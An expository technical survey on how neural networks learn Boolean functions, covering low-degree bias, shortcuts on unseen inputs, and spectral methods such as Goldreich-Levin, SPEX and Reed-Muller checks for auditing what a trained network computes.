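Some tasks make a network less likely to learn the hidden bits. Predicting x₃ has degree 1 from the observed bits but degree 3 from the hidden ones, because x₃ = x₁x₂z₁. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why training a network to reproduce its input often gives poor representations. Training it to fill in a masked part of an image is probably better, since that task is simpler with a representation of what the image shows.

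### Which hidden bits the network recovers

The multi-task theorem doesn't determine which intermediate bits the network will compute. Any scrambled version of the hidden bits that loses no information would also let it solve every task. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, their average complexity is the same under every such code in the limit of many tasks. Scrambling the bits makes some functions simpler and others more complex, but it only reorders the complete list of functions, so the average doesn't change.

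Favoring simple tasks can break this tie. Suppose we choose each task by first drawing a degree k, where every degree from 1 to d has nonzero probability, and then drawing a random function of the hidden bits with degree at most k. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest solution recovers the hidden bits exactly, except for their order and signs.

The proof needs tasks of degree 1, which for ±1 answers means that the label is sometimes a hidden bit or its opposite. Without them, the wrong code can tie with the right one. With three hidden bits, one such code is

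(z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₃)

Multiplying the code's first two bits gives z₂, and multiplying its first and third gives z₃. A function has degree at most 2 in the hidden bits exactly when it has degree at most 2 in the code's bits, so the average cost is the same. Zhang and colleagues expect such ties to be rare with more hidden bits, but have not proved it.

Other assumptions can also make it possible to recover the hidden variables. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) proved that if a network's representation has at least as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, the best encoder is a linear function of those variables. Identifying the individual variables requires further conditions, such as only a few being active at a time.

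Recovering the hidden bits can help with inputs missing from training. In the XOR example, the minimum-degree interpolator is wrong at the missing corner. But if earlier training on all inputs has given the network x₀ and x₀x₁ as hidden bits, the simplest function of those bits that fits the data copies x₀x₁, which is correct on every input.

But the function that uses the hidden bits can itself be a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that if at most r hidden bits are ever −1 in training, a network with the right hidden bits will have zero error on certain parities of more than r of them. This cannot be correct as written, because the proof gives the final function a degree of at most r, and no such function equals a parity of more than r bits. The proof describes the low-degree fit, which fails on unseen inputs even when the network computes it from the right variables.

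### Architecture and experiments

Degree measures a function's complexity in terms of parities, but a real network builds functions from its own components. Zhang and colleagues proved that their identification result still holds if those components preserve the degree of every parity. They also constructed components that make some large parities as simple as single bits, and the simplest solution built from them can be a scrambled code.

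Their experiments tested this on real-valued data. They replaced half of the ReLU units in each layer of a fully connected network with equal numbers of units that return z and units that return z². The networks learned polynomials on inputs between −1 and 1 and were tested on inputs between −2 and 2. The modified networks had much lower error on polynomials of degree 2 and 3. The same change helped a transformer predict the paths of falling and colliding balls that were larger and faster than any in training.

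These results support the claim that a network extrapolates better when its components suit the task. (The height of a falling ball is a quadratic function of time.) Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks, so the results don't test the multi-task theorem.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) varied the number of tasks used to train transformers. The tasks were geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The models saw only arbitrary city labels and the answers, never the coordinates. Models trained on one task reached high accuracy, with one exception, but internally they arranged the cities differently from task to task and even between runs. Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar arrangements, even when they had no task in common. They averaged about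 0.85 in the later layers on a similarity score where 1 means the same arrangement up to rotation and scale.

The exception was deciding whether two line segments cross. Models could not learn this task on its own, but they learned it when they also trained on any other task. Park suggests that the other task supplied coordinates that the models could use for the crossing task.

This fits the idea that shared tasks favour shared variables, but similar representations are weak evidence of similar computation. *Not all solutions are created equal*, a 2026 analysis of two-layer linear networks, shows that neither a network's hidden representations nor the function it computes determines the other.

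### Does training minimise summed degree?

Nobody has derived the low realization degree assumption from gradient descent in deep networks. The proof that training finds a low-degree function applies to random-features models, whose fixed hidden layer cannot learn to compute hidden bits. For networks that can learn to compute them, the evidence for a low-degree preference concerns the input-output function, which is the same for every exact realization on the full domain.

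The result also depends on whether a parity used in several tasks is counted once or once per task. In the nine-bit example, the flat solution to ten tasks has a total of 90 because the product of all nine bits is counted ten times. A network could compute that product once and use it for every task. If repeated parities were counted only once, the flat solution's total would be 9 for any number of tasks, and the layered solution would never have a lower total.

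Summed degree is also a poor guide to how hard a solution is to find. 32-bit parity has a summed degree of 32 as a single flat function and 62 as a tree of 31 two-bit XORs. Yet a transformer learned the tree when its intermediate steps were supervised, while training on final answers alone failed.

A linear formula could recover the cities' coordinates from the internal states of most of Park's single-task models, even though a single task should favour a flat solution. One likely reason is that a single map can serve all of the nearly 13 million pairs of cities. Degree does not measure how much the map simplifies the solution, because a function with one large parity has the same degree as a function with thousands of parities of that size.

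### When the right variables are already in the input

A model can also receive the right variables and combine them incorrectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied this in kernel models, which have fixed features. The inputs encode separate components, such as shape and colour, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. On a new input, such a model can only add up values for the components and combinations that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

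With two components, a new pair has no value of its own, so the output is one value for each item. That rules out some simple relations. Suppose A and B belong to one group, C and D belong to another, and the task is to say whether two items belong together. If all four pairs below are new, then

f(A,B) + f(C,D) = f(A,D) + f(C,B)

because each side adds up the same four values. The pairs on the left belong together and those on the right do not, so no cutoff can get all four right. This is XOR again, with groups in place of bits.

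Even on tasks that addition can solve, the models have two characteristic failures, one of which is the memorization leak. Suppose a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but one number in every training pair is zero. To fit 3 + 0 = 3, it can assign the value to the number 3 or to the pair (3, 0). Training favours small weights, so the model splits the value between them. If the features represent single numbers twice as strongly as pairs, two thirds of the value goes to the number. For a new pair such as (3, 4), the model has only the single numbers' shares to add, so it returns about 4.67 instead of 7. With four different numbers in the role of zero, the single numbers' share rises to 89%.

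The other failure is shortcut bias. In one task, a context bit says which of two features determines the category. The training data leave out every case in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. In the remaining data, two thirds of the examples in context 1 belong to category 1, and two thirds of those in context 2 belong to category 2. A model can therefore guess from the context alone and memorise the exceptions. This guess is always wrong on the omitted cases. The kernel models got either all of these cases right or none, depending on how strongly their features represented pairs.

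Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar failures in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on combinations of images. On addition, the outputs for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. On the context task, accuracy on the omitted cases was below chance. The theorem covers only fixed features, so it need not hold for networks that learn new features.

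### Skipping the steps of a sequential task

Some tasks have an obvious sequence of steps. For example, a finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. The parity automaton stores one bit and flips it whenever it reads a 1. A recurrent network can follow these steps directly, but a transformer usually has far fewer layers than the string has symbols, so it can't use a separate layer for each symbol.

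In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on strings of length T with a number of layers proportional to log T. Each symbol defines a map from old states to new ones, and the transformer combines these maps instead of tracking states. It combines neighbouring maps by the same kind of doubling that Wang and colleagues used, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols.

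Some automata need even fewer layers. A transformer can compute parity in one layer by using attention to count the 1s and the rest of the layer to look up whether the count is even. It never computes the parity of the first two bits, then the first three, and so on. The lookup has to grow with the length of the string, which is consistent with the proof that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity at every length.

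Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than steps. The name is misleading for anyone interested in misgeneralization, because the solutions are correct on every string of the given length.

Training produced solutions of this kind, though not reliably. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. Accuracy on parity fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half. Only about one random 100-bit string in 60,000 has more than 70 1s, so a network that counts them is trained on almost no strings with such totals. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. LSTMs had perfect accuracy in both tests, as did transformers that learned to write out each state and attend mainly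 to recent states.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, compared the cost of different routes to the same answer. Their networks receive k reversible moves, such as rotations and reflections of a polygon, and return the single move with the same overall effect. A two-layer network has nowhere to store partial results, so it must combine all k moves at once. It does this by adding and subtracting powers of sums. For two inputs the formula is

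(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

and for k inputs there are 2ᵏ sign patterns to cover. To add numbers modulo 10, their construction needs 30 hidden neurons for two numbers and 28,160 for ten. They proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

A recurrent network can instead combine the moves one at a time, and a deep network can combine neighbouring pairs in about log₂ k layers. Neither network's width has to grow exponentially with k. Marchetti and colleagues built these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them, although trained recurrent networks had some of the predicted internal structure.

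Chance can also decide which method a network learns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements, as in the log-depth construction. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identified the correct order among those remaining. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model followed the rearrangements one by one. The two methods sometimes differed greatly in accuracy on long sequences. The method learned varied from run to run, but training a model first on a related task could steer it towards one of them.

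### Why testing outputs is not enough

If two networks give the same output on every input of a given length, they can differ on those inputs only in their internal values, which output tests don't measure.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed an extreme example with two networks. One has four noisy parity units connected in loops, and the other is a simple chain with no loops. At a chosen delay, both give the same output probabilities for every input, so input-output trials provide no evidence about which network is running, however many are run. Recording a single internal unit reached odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four reached the same odds after about four.

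Ordinary training also produces networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report the running parity of six-bit strings, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the values of some hidden units with values from a different string and checked whether the output changed as it should if those units carried the parity. For the output to change as expected more than 90% of the time, they had to replace two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in one network.

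Networks with these differences can agree on every input checked and still disagree on longer ones. A network that updates one bit at a time can apply the same rule to each extra bit, while one that counts must determine whether a new total is odd or even. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) presents evidence that transformers, unlike recurrent networks, tend to learn a separate solution for each length. But in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), recurrence helped only when the operations and positions had a suitable representation, and accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

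The steps also matter when someone adds new information. Park took a model trained on all seven geometric tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using examples from one task at a time. After training on angle examples, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distance examples, it could use them only for distances, even though it had learned all seven tasks together.

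## How to measure the spectrum of a trained network

Anyone who has a trained network can run it on inputs of their choice. For a network with 50 input bits, learning about the function it computes takes between a few thousand and about 10¹⁵ runs, depending on the question.

### Checking one proposed rule

Suppose someone proposes that a network computes the parity χ_S. One can estimate that parity's coefficient in the network's function f by running the network on uniformly random inputs and averaging f(x)χ_S(x). If the network returns ±1, every term in the average is also ±1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives the number of runs m that keeps the error below ε except with probability δ:

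m = 2 ln(2/δ)/ε²

An error of 0.05 with 99% confidence requires 2 × 5.3/0.0025, or about 4,200 runs. This number doesn't depend on the number of input bits or the size of the parity, so 4,200 runs are enough for a single bit or a parity of a thousand bits.

The method also works for rules that are not parities. For any rule h that returns ±1, the average of f(x)h(x) equals 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which the network and the rule disagree. An error of 0.05 in this average is therefore an error of 2.5 percentage points in the disagreement rate.

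If the network agrees with the rule on all 4,200 randomly sampled inputs, we can be 99% confident that it disagrees with the rule on less than about 0.11% of all inputs. With 50 input bits, that could still mean more than a trillion wrong answers, so a random sample can't prove that a network is a faithful solution. To expose a shortcut, the sample must also include inputs from the unseen domain.

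### Finding every large coefficient

Without a proposed rule, one can use the same random inputs to estimate many coefficients. There are 20,876 parities of at most three bits out of 50, and about 12,200 random inputs are enough to estimate all their coefficients to within 0.05. (Adding up the squares of these estimates would not give the total low-degree weight. Sampling error adds about 1/12,200 to each square, which comes to 1.7 over all the parities, more than the function's entire weight.)

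This approach misses larger parities. For the 10.3 billion parities of ten bits, about 23,000 random inputs would contain enough information, but someone would have to compute 10.3 billion averages. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which comes from cryptography, avoids listing the candidates. It finds every coefficient of size τ or more, for a threshold τ chosen in advance:

1. Put all 2ⁿ parities in one bucket.
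2. Split a bucket in two, according to whether the parities contain the next input bit.
3. Estimate the weight of each half, meaning the sum of its squared coefficients.
4. Discard any half whose estimated weight is at most τ²/2.
5. Repeat until every remaining bucket holds a single parity.

The difficult step is weighing a bucket without computing its coefficients one by one. After k splits, a bucket contains every parity that includes a particular set S of the first k bits, along with any of the later bits. To weigh it, draw random values x for the later bits and two independent sets of random values, y and y′, for the first k bits. Then run the network on both inputs and compute

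f(y, x) χ_S(y) × f(y′, x) χ_S(y′)

The average of this product over many draws is the bucket's weight. For a fixed x, averaging f(y, x)χ_S(y) over y removes every parity outside the bucket and leaves a function of x whose coefficients are those in the bucket. The product of the values at two independent draws of y, with the same x, averages to the square of this function. By Parseval's identity, the average of that square over x is the bucket's weight.

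A coefficient of size τ contributes τ² to its bucket, so the search never discards that bucket if the estimates are accurate to within τ²/4. The total weight is 1, so at most 4/τ² buckets survive at any stage, as O'Donnell shows in his textbook.

For a ten-bit parity among 50 bits, every split puts all the weight in one half, so the search keeps one bucket throughout and needs only 100 weighings. With τ = 1/2, each weighing takes about 10,000 runs, or about a million in total. The search saves nothing on the majority of three bits, because the first two splits divide the weight evenly and only the last produces empty buckets.

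Halving the threshold τ can multiply the total number of runs by about 64, because it allows up to four times as many buckets and each bucket needs about 16 times as many runs to estimate its weight. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes variants in which the factor is only about 4.

*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues, 2023) tried the search on TurboAE, a network trained to encode 100-bit messages so that they survive a noisy channel. The paper analysed one output bit from each of the three parts of TurboAE's encoder.

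| Part of the encoder | Large coefficients found | Runs per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 on a five-bit parity | 200 |
| 2 | 1.0 on a four-bit parity | 25 |
| 3 | About ±0.5 on each of four parities | 800 |

The first part computes the negative of a parity, except on about 9% of inputs. The second computes a parity exactly. The third part's exact formula, known from earlier work, is the XOR of three bits with the AND of two others. In ±1 notation, an AND of two bits has four coefficients of size 1/2, which explains why four parities have equally large coefficients in the third part.

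Devroye and colleagues repeated the search at different thresholds and looked for the highest one that gave the same parities each time, because they had no theory for choosing the threshold.

### Computing the whole spectrum

Computing the exact spectrum requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ inputs. The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform starts with a list of these outputs, indexed by input. For each input bit in turn, it replaces every pair of entries whose indices differ only in that bit with their sum and difference. Dividing the final list by 2ⁿ gives all the coefficients.

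*Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) computed exact transforms for up to 28 bits at 1.64 billion coefficients per second. A 28-bit transform has 268 million coefficients, so at that speed, running the network on all 268 million inputs would take far longer than the transform. Each additional bit doubles the number of runs.

| Question about a ±1 network with 50 input bits | Runs needed |
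|---|---|
| How well does it match one proposed rule? | 4,200 |
| What are its coefficients on parities of up to three bits? | 12,200 |
| Which coefficients have size 1/2 or more? | About 1 million for a single parity, at most about 20 million for any function |
| What is its exact spectrum? | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

(The first two rows allow an error of 0.05, and the first three have 99% confidence.)

### Rules that are hard to learn but easy to check

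Checking whether a trained network computes a particular ten-bit parity among 50 bits takes only 4,200 runs, while gradient descent can need about 10 billion examples to detect a typical signal from that parity. The check needs far fewer because it tests one known parity, and training has to distinguish the right one from billions of others. A designer who already knows the rule can therefore use it in a test even if the network could never have learned it.

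Even without a proposed rule, finding the parity in a trained network is much easier than learning it from examples, because the search can choose its inputs. Each weighing compares two inputs that share all their later bits, and two random 50-bit examples almost never do. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) note in *Lecture 18* that nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from uniformly random examples alone. Designers who have only labelled data face this problem for the intended function, but they can run their own network on any input they choose.

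Some simple rules have no large coefficients. For example, one rule splits 50 bits into pairs, ANDs each pair and XORs the 25 results. Every coefficient of this rule has size 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003, so the Goldreich-Levin search would find nothing at any practical threshold. Someone who guessed the rule could still confirm it with 4,200 runs. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) extends the search from parities to quadratic rules like this one.

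### Searching among neurons

The same search can also look for groups of neurons that act together. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a bit, on or off, and the rest of the network as a function of those bits. A large coefficient on a set of several neurons suggests that the output depends on their combined state.

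Most on/off patterns never occur when the network processes real data, and its output on those patterns is weak evidence of how it normally works. Activation Spectroscopy therefore treats the function as zero on them and estimates the coefficients from the patterns that do occur. This makes some parities interchangeable. In one example from the paper, a layer has five neurons but only four patterns occur. On these patterns, x₃ and x₄ always equal x₁x₂, x₅ is always +1, and the output equals x₃. Eight of the 32 parities then match the output perfectly, including the product of all five neurons.

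To avoid needlessly large groups, the method leaves out any neuron that correlates with a product of neurons already in the group. The result is a short description of the data, but the eight parities would differ on new patterns, and we can't tell from the four observed patterns which of them the later layers compute.

Reing and colleagues first tested Activation Spectroscopy on a known function of four bits, where it recovered each bit's influence exactly. They then added a fifth input that never changed. All eight standard methods they compared it with assigned importance to this input, often more than to any other, while Activation Spectroscopy assigned it none. With 96 irrelevant random bits and 1,000 samples per estimate, Activation Spectroscopy's error was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. With 50 samples, its error rose to 0.19 and it reliably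 found only the largest coefficients.

They also searched one layer of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, for groups of up to four neurons. For 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, changing the neurons in at least one of the groups they found changed the model's classification. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often changing randomly chosen neurons would do the same. The evidence that the neurons act jointly is weaker, because changing them individually gave a different result from changing the whole group in only 0.96% of cases. In one of these cases, changing a single neuron altered the predicted sentiment, but changing it together with two others did not.

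Reducing each neuron to on or off could also discard information. In these experiments, every on/off pattern corresponded to a single set of exact activation values, but Reing and colleagues do not know whether this holds for other networks.

### Words as bits

A prompt for a language model contains far too many bits to analyse directly. *SPEX*, short for Spectral Explainer (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), uses one bit for each word, sentence or image patch to record whether it is present or masked. *SPEX* gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", whose six words produce 64 masked versions. The function is the model's score for positive sentiment on each version. SPEX identifies the double negative "never fails" as a pair, whereas methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" individually with positive sentiment. Each prompt has its own spectrum, which describes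 how the model responds to masked versions of that prompt.

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that most of these involve fewer than five words. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into 256 groups and measures only the sum of each group. If a group contains one large coefficient, SPEX can identify it by flipping a chosen set of bits in every mask. The flip reverses the coefficient's sign only if its parity contains an odd number of the flipped bits. SPEX decodes the pattern of signs with an algorithm from error-correcting codes. About 50 such flips are enough to identify any parity of up to five words out of 1,000.

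Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 words or other features, while SPEX handles about 1,000. Its reconstructions of the models' outputs were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that score features separately. But SPEX needs to run the model about 20,000 times for a prompt with 100 features, which takes a lot of compute if the model is large.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of words had one of the largest coefficients, the coefficients of the groups formed by removing one word were also among the largest more than 80% of the time on average. Decision trees learn this staircase structure well, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of small trees to the model's outputs on random masks, then calculates the trees' coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough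 to reproduce the outputs as accurately as the full set. Unlike the Goldreich-Levin search, ProxySPEX would probably miss a large parity with no smaller terms beneath it, because no first split would improve the trees' fit.

The bits can also represent parts of the training data or the network. Butler and colleagues used them to record which images were in a classifier's training set and which attention heads were active in an eight-billion-parameter language model.

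Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a case that looks much like a shortcut. They rewrote the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, so that it had one clearly correct answer. GPT-4o mini gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP, a method that scores words separately, attributed the failures to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The model had apparently responded to the wording of the familiar dilemma instead of the changed question. The replacement result is stronger evidence for this than the interaction's coefficient, because it tests a prediction on new prompts.

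### Simplicity in another basis

Functions other than parities can also serve as building blocks. *Learning to Understand* (2024), a predecessor of SPEX, used ANDs, which are products of 0/1 bits. Kang and colleagues report that this method failed in practice because its building blocks overlap, which amplifies noise.

The algebraic normal form is a related expansion for functions that return a single bit. It writes the function as an XOR of ANDs, which is a polynomial in 0/1 bits with arithmetic modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Every function has exactly one algebraic normal form, and its algebraic degree is the number of bits in its largest AND.

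| Function | Algebraic normal form | Fourier degree | Algebraic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ | n | 1 |
| AND of n bits | x₁x₂…xₙ | n | n |
| Majority of three | x₁x₂ ⊕ x₁x₃ ⊕ x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 |
| OR of two bits | x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 |

(The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR.)

Parity therefore has the highest possible Fourier degree but nearly the lowest possible algebraic degree. The choice of basis can also reverse which of two solutions is simpler. In the example of XOR with a missing corner, networks tend towards a fit of low Fourier degree whose sign is OR. XOR has a lower algebraic degree than OR, so a learner biased towards low algebraic degree would get the missing corner right.

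The intended function doesn't always have the simplest algebraic form. In the three-voter example, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, so the term x₁x₂ is 0 on every training input. Dropping it leaves x₁x₃ ⊕ x₂x₃, which has the same algebraic degree as majority and one fewer term, but is wrong on both unseen inputs.

The algebraic form is also very sensitive to errors. The coefficient on the AND of a set of bits is the XOR of the function's outputs on all inputs whose 1s lie within that set. Every coefficient therefore depends on the all-zeros input, and a single wrong output there flips all 2ⁿ of them. The same error changes each Fourier coefficient by only 2/2ⁿ, because a Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ inputs.

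For the parity of ten bits, one wrong answer at the all-zeros input turns an algebraic normal form with 10 terms into one with 1,014. The same error changes each Fourier coefficient by about 0.002. An error at the all-ones input would add only one algebraic term, so the number of terms that change depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

### Verifying a rule despite errors

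Testing a network by comparing its algebraic form with that of the intended function is a mistake, because errors on a few inputs can greatly change that form. Jha's *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery* describes how a network can differ from a parity rule on only a few hundred inputs and still have an algebraic form with 24,998 terms. An exact comparison would reject this network even though it has nearly learned the rule. Testing accuracy on easy inputs can lead to the opposite mistake of accepting a shortcut that happens to be right on them.

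Jha's method uses Reed-Muller codes, a family of error-correcting codes. Each code consists of the truth tables of all functions of m bits with algebraic degree at most r. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) states that any two different truth tables in the code differ in at least 2^(m−r) places. If a network's truth table differs from one of them in fewer than half that many places, no other truth table in the code is as close.

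With ten input bits, any two different functions of algebraic degree 1 differ on at least 512 of the 1,024 inputs, so the nearest such function is unique with up to 255 wrong answers. Virtual Labs' *Majority Logic Decoding of Reed-Muller Codes* explains how to find it by majority vote. If a function has algebraic degree 1, flipping bit xᵢ always changes the output when xᵢ is in the formula and never does when it is not. The 1,024 inputs form 512 pairs that differ only in xᵢ, and each pair gives one vote on whether xᵢ is in the formula. Each wrong answer affects at most one vote, so 255 wrong answers cannot change the majority.

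The guarantee weakens quickly for more complex rules. In the sum of two eight-bit numbers, the lowest bit is an XOR, but each carry raises the algebraic degree by one. The eighth bit has degree 8, so decoding can correct at most 127 errors across the 65,536 inputs, an error rate of 0.19%.

Jha also compares the network's Fourier spectrum with that of the candidate rule. If the two functions disagree on a fraction δ of the inputs, their outputs differ by 2 on those inputs and by 0 elsewhere. By Parseval's identity, the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients is therefore exactly 4δ. For a network that is wrong on 2% of inputs, the sum is 0.08, however many algebraic terms the errors create. The sum contains no more information than the error rate. The Reed-Muller code also guarantees that no other rule of the same or lower algebraic degree fits as well.

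Jha tested the method on 25 combinations of task and output bit, with parity, modular addition and modular multiplication as the tasks. The method ranked the correct rule first in 23 of them. In the other two, the network had not learned the output bit, so the correct rule should not have ranked first.

These rankings compare only a small bank of plausible rules that the experimenter supplies. If a network computes a rule outside the bank, some candidate still ranks first, and only a high error rate shows that the match is poor. A bank is easy to write for arithmetic, where people know both the intended function and the likely mistakes.

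The errors that remain after a match can follow a pattern. For modular multiplication, Jha used a simple score to divide the inputs into high-risk and low-risk groups, and the networks failed 3 to 10 times as often on the high-risk group. If the errors were random, the two groups would have similar failure rates. A network can therefore pass the test and still make systematic mistakes on a recognisable class of inputs.

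## What spectral tests can say about misgeneralization

A model misgeneralizes when it behaves competently outside its training data but follows the wrong rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples with two unknown variables each. Gopher then asked "What's 6?" before evaluating 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

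Shah and colleagues distinguish such cases from networks that break on unfamiliar inputs. Their definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so it is easy to apply to functions of bits. A network misgeneralizes if its answers on unseen inputs match a coherent rule other than the intended one, and networks' preference for low-degree functions suggests which rule to look for.

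### An audit based on low degree

Designers can work out a likely shortcut in advance and then test for it:

1. Write down the intended function.
2. List the constraints that all training inputs obey, each as a polynomial that equals zero on those inputs.
3. Find the lowest-degree function that fits the training data under those constraints.
4. Find inputs where this function and the intended one give different answers.
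5. Run the network on those inputs and compare its answers with both functions.

Finding the lowest-degree fit is routine when few bits matter. With ten relevant bits, a function has 1,024 coefficients, and each seen input gives one linear equation in those coefficients. A computer can minimise the weight at degree 10 subject to those equations, keep that minimum fixed while minimising the weight at degree 9, and so on down to degree 0.

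For XOR with a missing corner, the audit correctly predicts that the standard transformers of Ma and colleagues get every unseen input wrong. For three-voter majority, it predicts 50% accuracy on unseen inputs, but the transformers' accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Designers would therefore have to test the particular network they plan to use.

### A frozen bit

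The simplest constraint is a bit that never changes. In an example from Abbe and colleagues, x₁ is always +1 in training and the target is

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄

The constraint is 1 − x₁ = 0, so x₁ can be replaced with 1 wherever it appears. The predicted shortcut is therefore x₂ + x₃x₄. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ also fits and has the same degree, but it has more weight at degree 2. On the unseen half of the inputs, where x₁ is −1, the three functions give different answers:

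| x₂ | x₃x₄ | Intended function | Predicted shortcut x₂ + x₃x₄ | Other fit x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The predicted shortcut is off by 4 in two of the four rows and correct in the others, so its mean squared error on the unseen half is (16 + 16)/4 = 8. Someone who tested only inputs where x₂ and x₃x₄ differ would find no errors.

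The error is four times the influence of x₁, for this target and any other. Write the target as A + x₁B, where neither A nor B contains x₁. The shortcut is A + B, so it differs from the target by 2B when x₁ is −1, and the mean squared error is four times the average of B². By Parseval's identity, that average is the total weight on parities that contain x₁, which is the influence of x₁. Here B is x₂ + x₃x₄, so the influence is 2 and the error is 8. For a target that returns ±1, the shortcut's error rate on the unseen half equals the influence.

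Before training, designers can therefore estimate how many errors a frozen bit would cause. A bit with an influence of 0.01 would cause errors on 1% of the unseen half of the inputs, and a bit with an influence of 1 would cause errors on all of them.

A trained network may also learn part of the intended function. If it keeps a share α of the term x₁x₂ and a share β of x₁x₃x₄, its output on the unseen half is

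(1 − 2α)x₂ + (1 − 2β)x₃x₄

Estimating these two coefficients from random inputs in the unseen half gives the leakage for each term separately.

### Pointer-value retrieval

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues tested the influence formula on pointer-value retrieval. In this task, the first few bits act as a pointer that selects a window of neighbouring bits from the rest of the input, and the label is a fixed function of that window, such as its parity or majority. The researchers trained a network with one bit outside the pointer frozen at +1, then tested it on uniformly random inputs. Freezing the bit removed some patterns from the windows that contained it, but those patterns still appeared in other windows. A network that applied one rule to every window could therefore have answered the unseen inputs correctly.

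Four pointer bits select one of 16 windows. If each window has three bits, three of the 16 windows contain the frozen bit. For parity, flipping a bit in the selected window always changes the answer, so the frozen bit's influence is 3/16, or 0.1875. For majority, flipping it changes the answer half the time, so the influence is about 0.094.

They compared a 12-layer transformer, a 12-layer MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network with four hidden layers. An MLP-Mixer resembles a transformer but mixes information between positions with small fully connected networks instead of attention. The table gives results for 20-bit inputs, averaged over 20 runs. The error is half the mean squared error over all inputs. It equals the influence if the network has learned the low-degree shortcut.

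| Function of the window | Influence | Fully connected | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 2 bits | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority of 4 bits | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The fully connected network and the transformer came within about 10% of the prediction. The MLP-Mixer's errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, so it did worse than a network that ignored the frozen bit would have. This can happen when a network attaches the frozen bit to terms that should not contain it. If the target were x₂ alone, a network that learned ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ would fit every training input but return 0 whenever x₁ was −1. In a smaller version of the task, the MLP-Mixer split a term this way, giving the constant and the frozen bit about equal coefficients.

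The transformer's error also exceeded the prediction on a 14-bit staircase, while the fully connected network's error stayed close to it. The influence therefore estimates the error well for some combinations of network and task, but it is not an upper limit.

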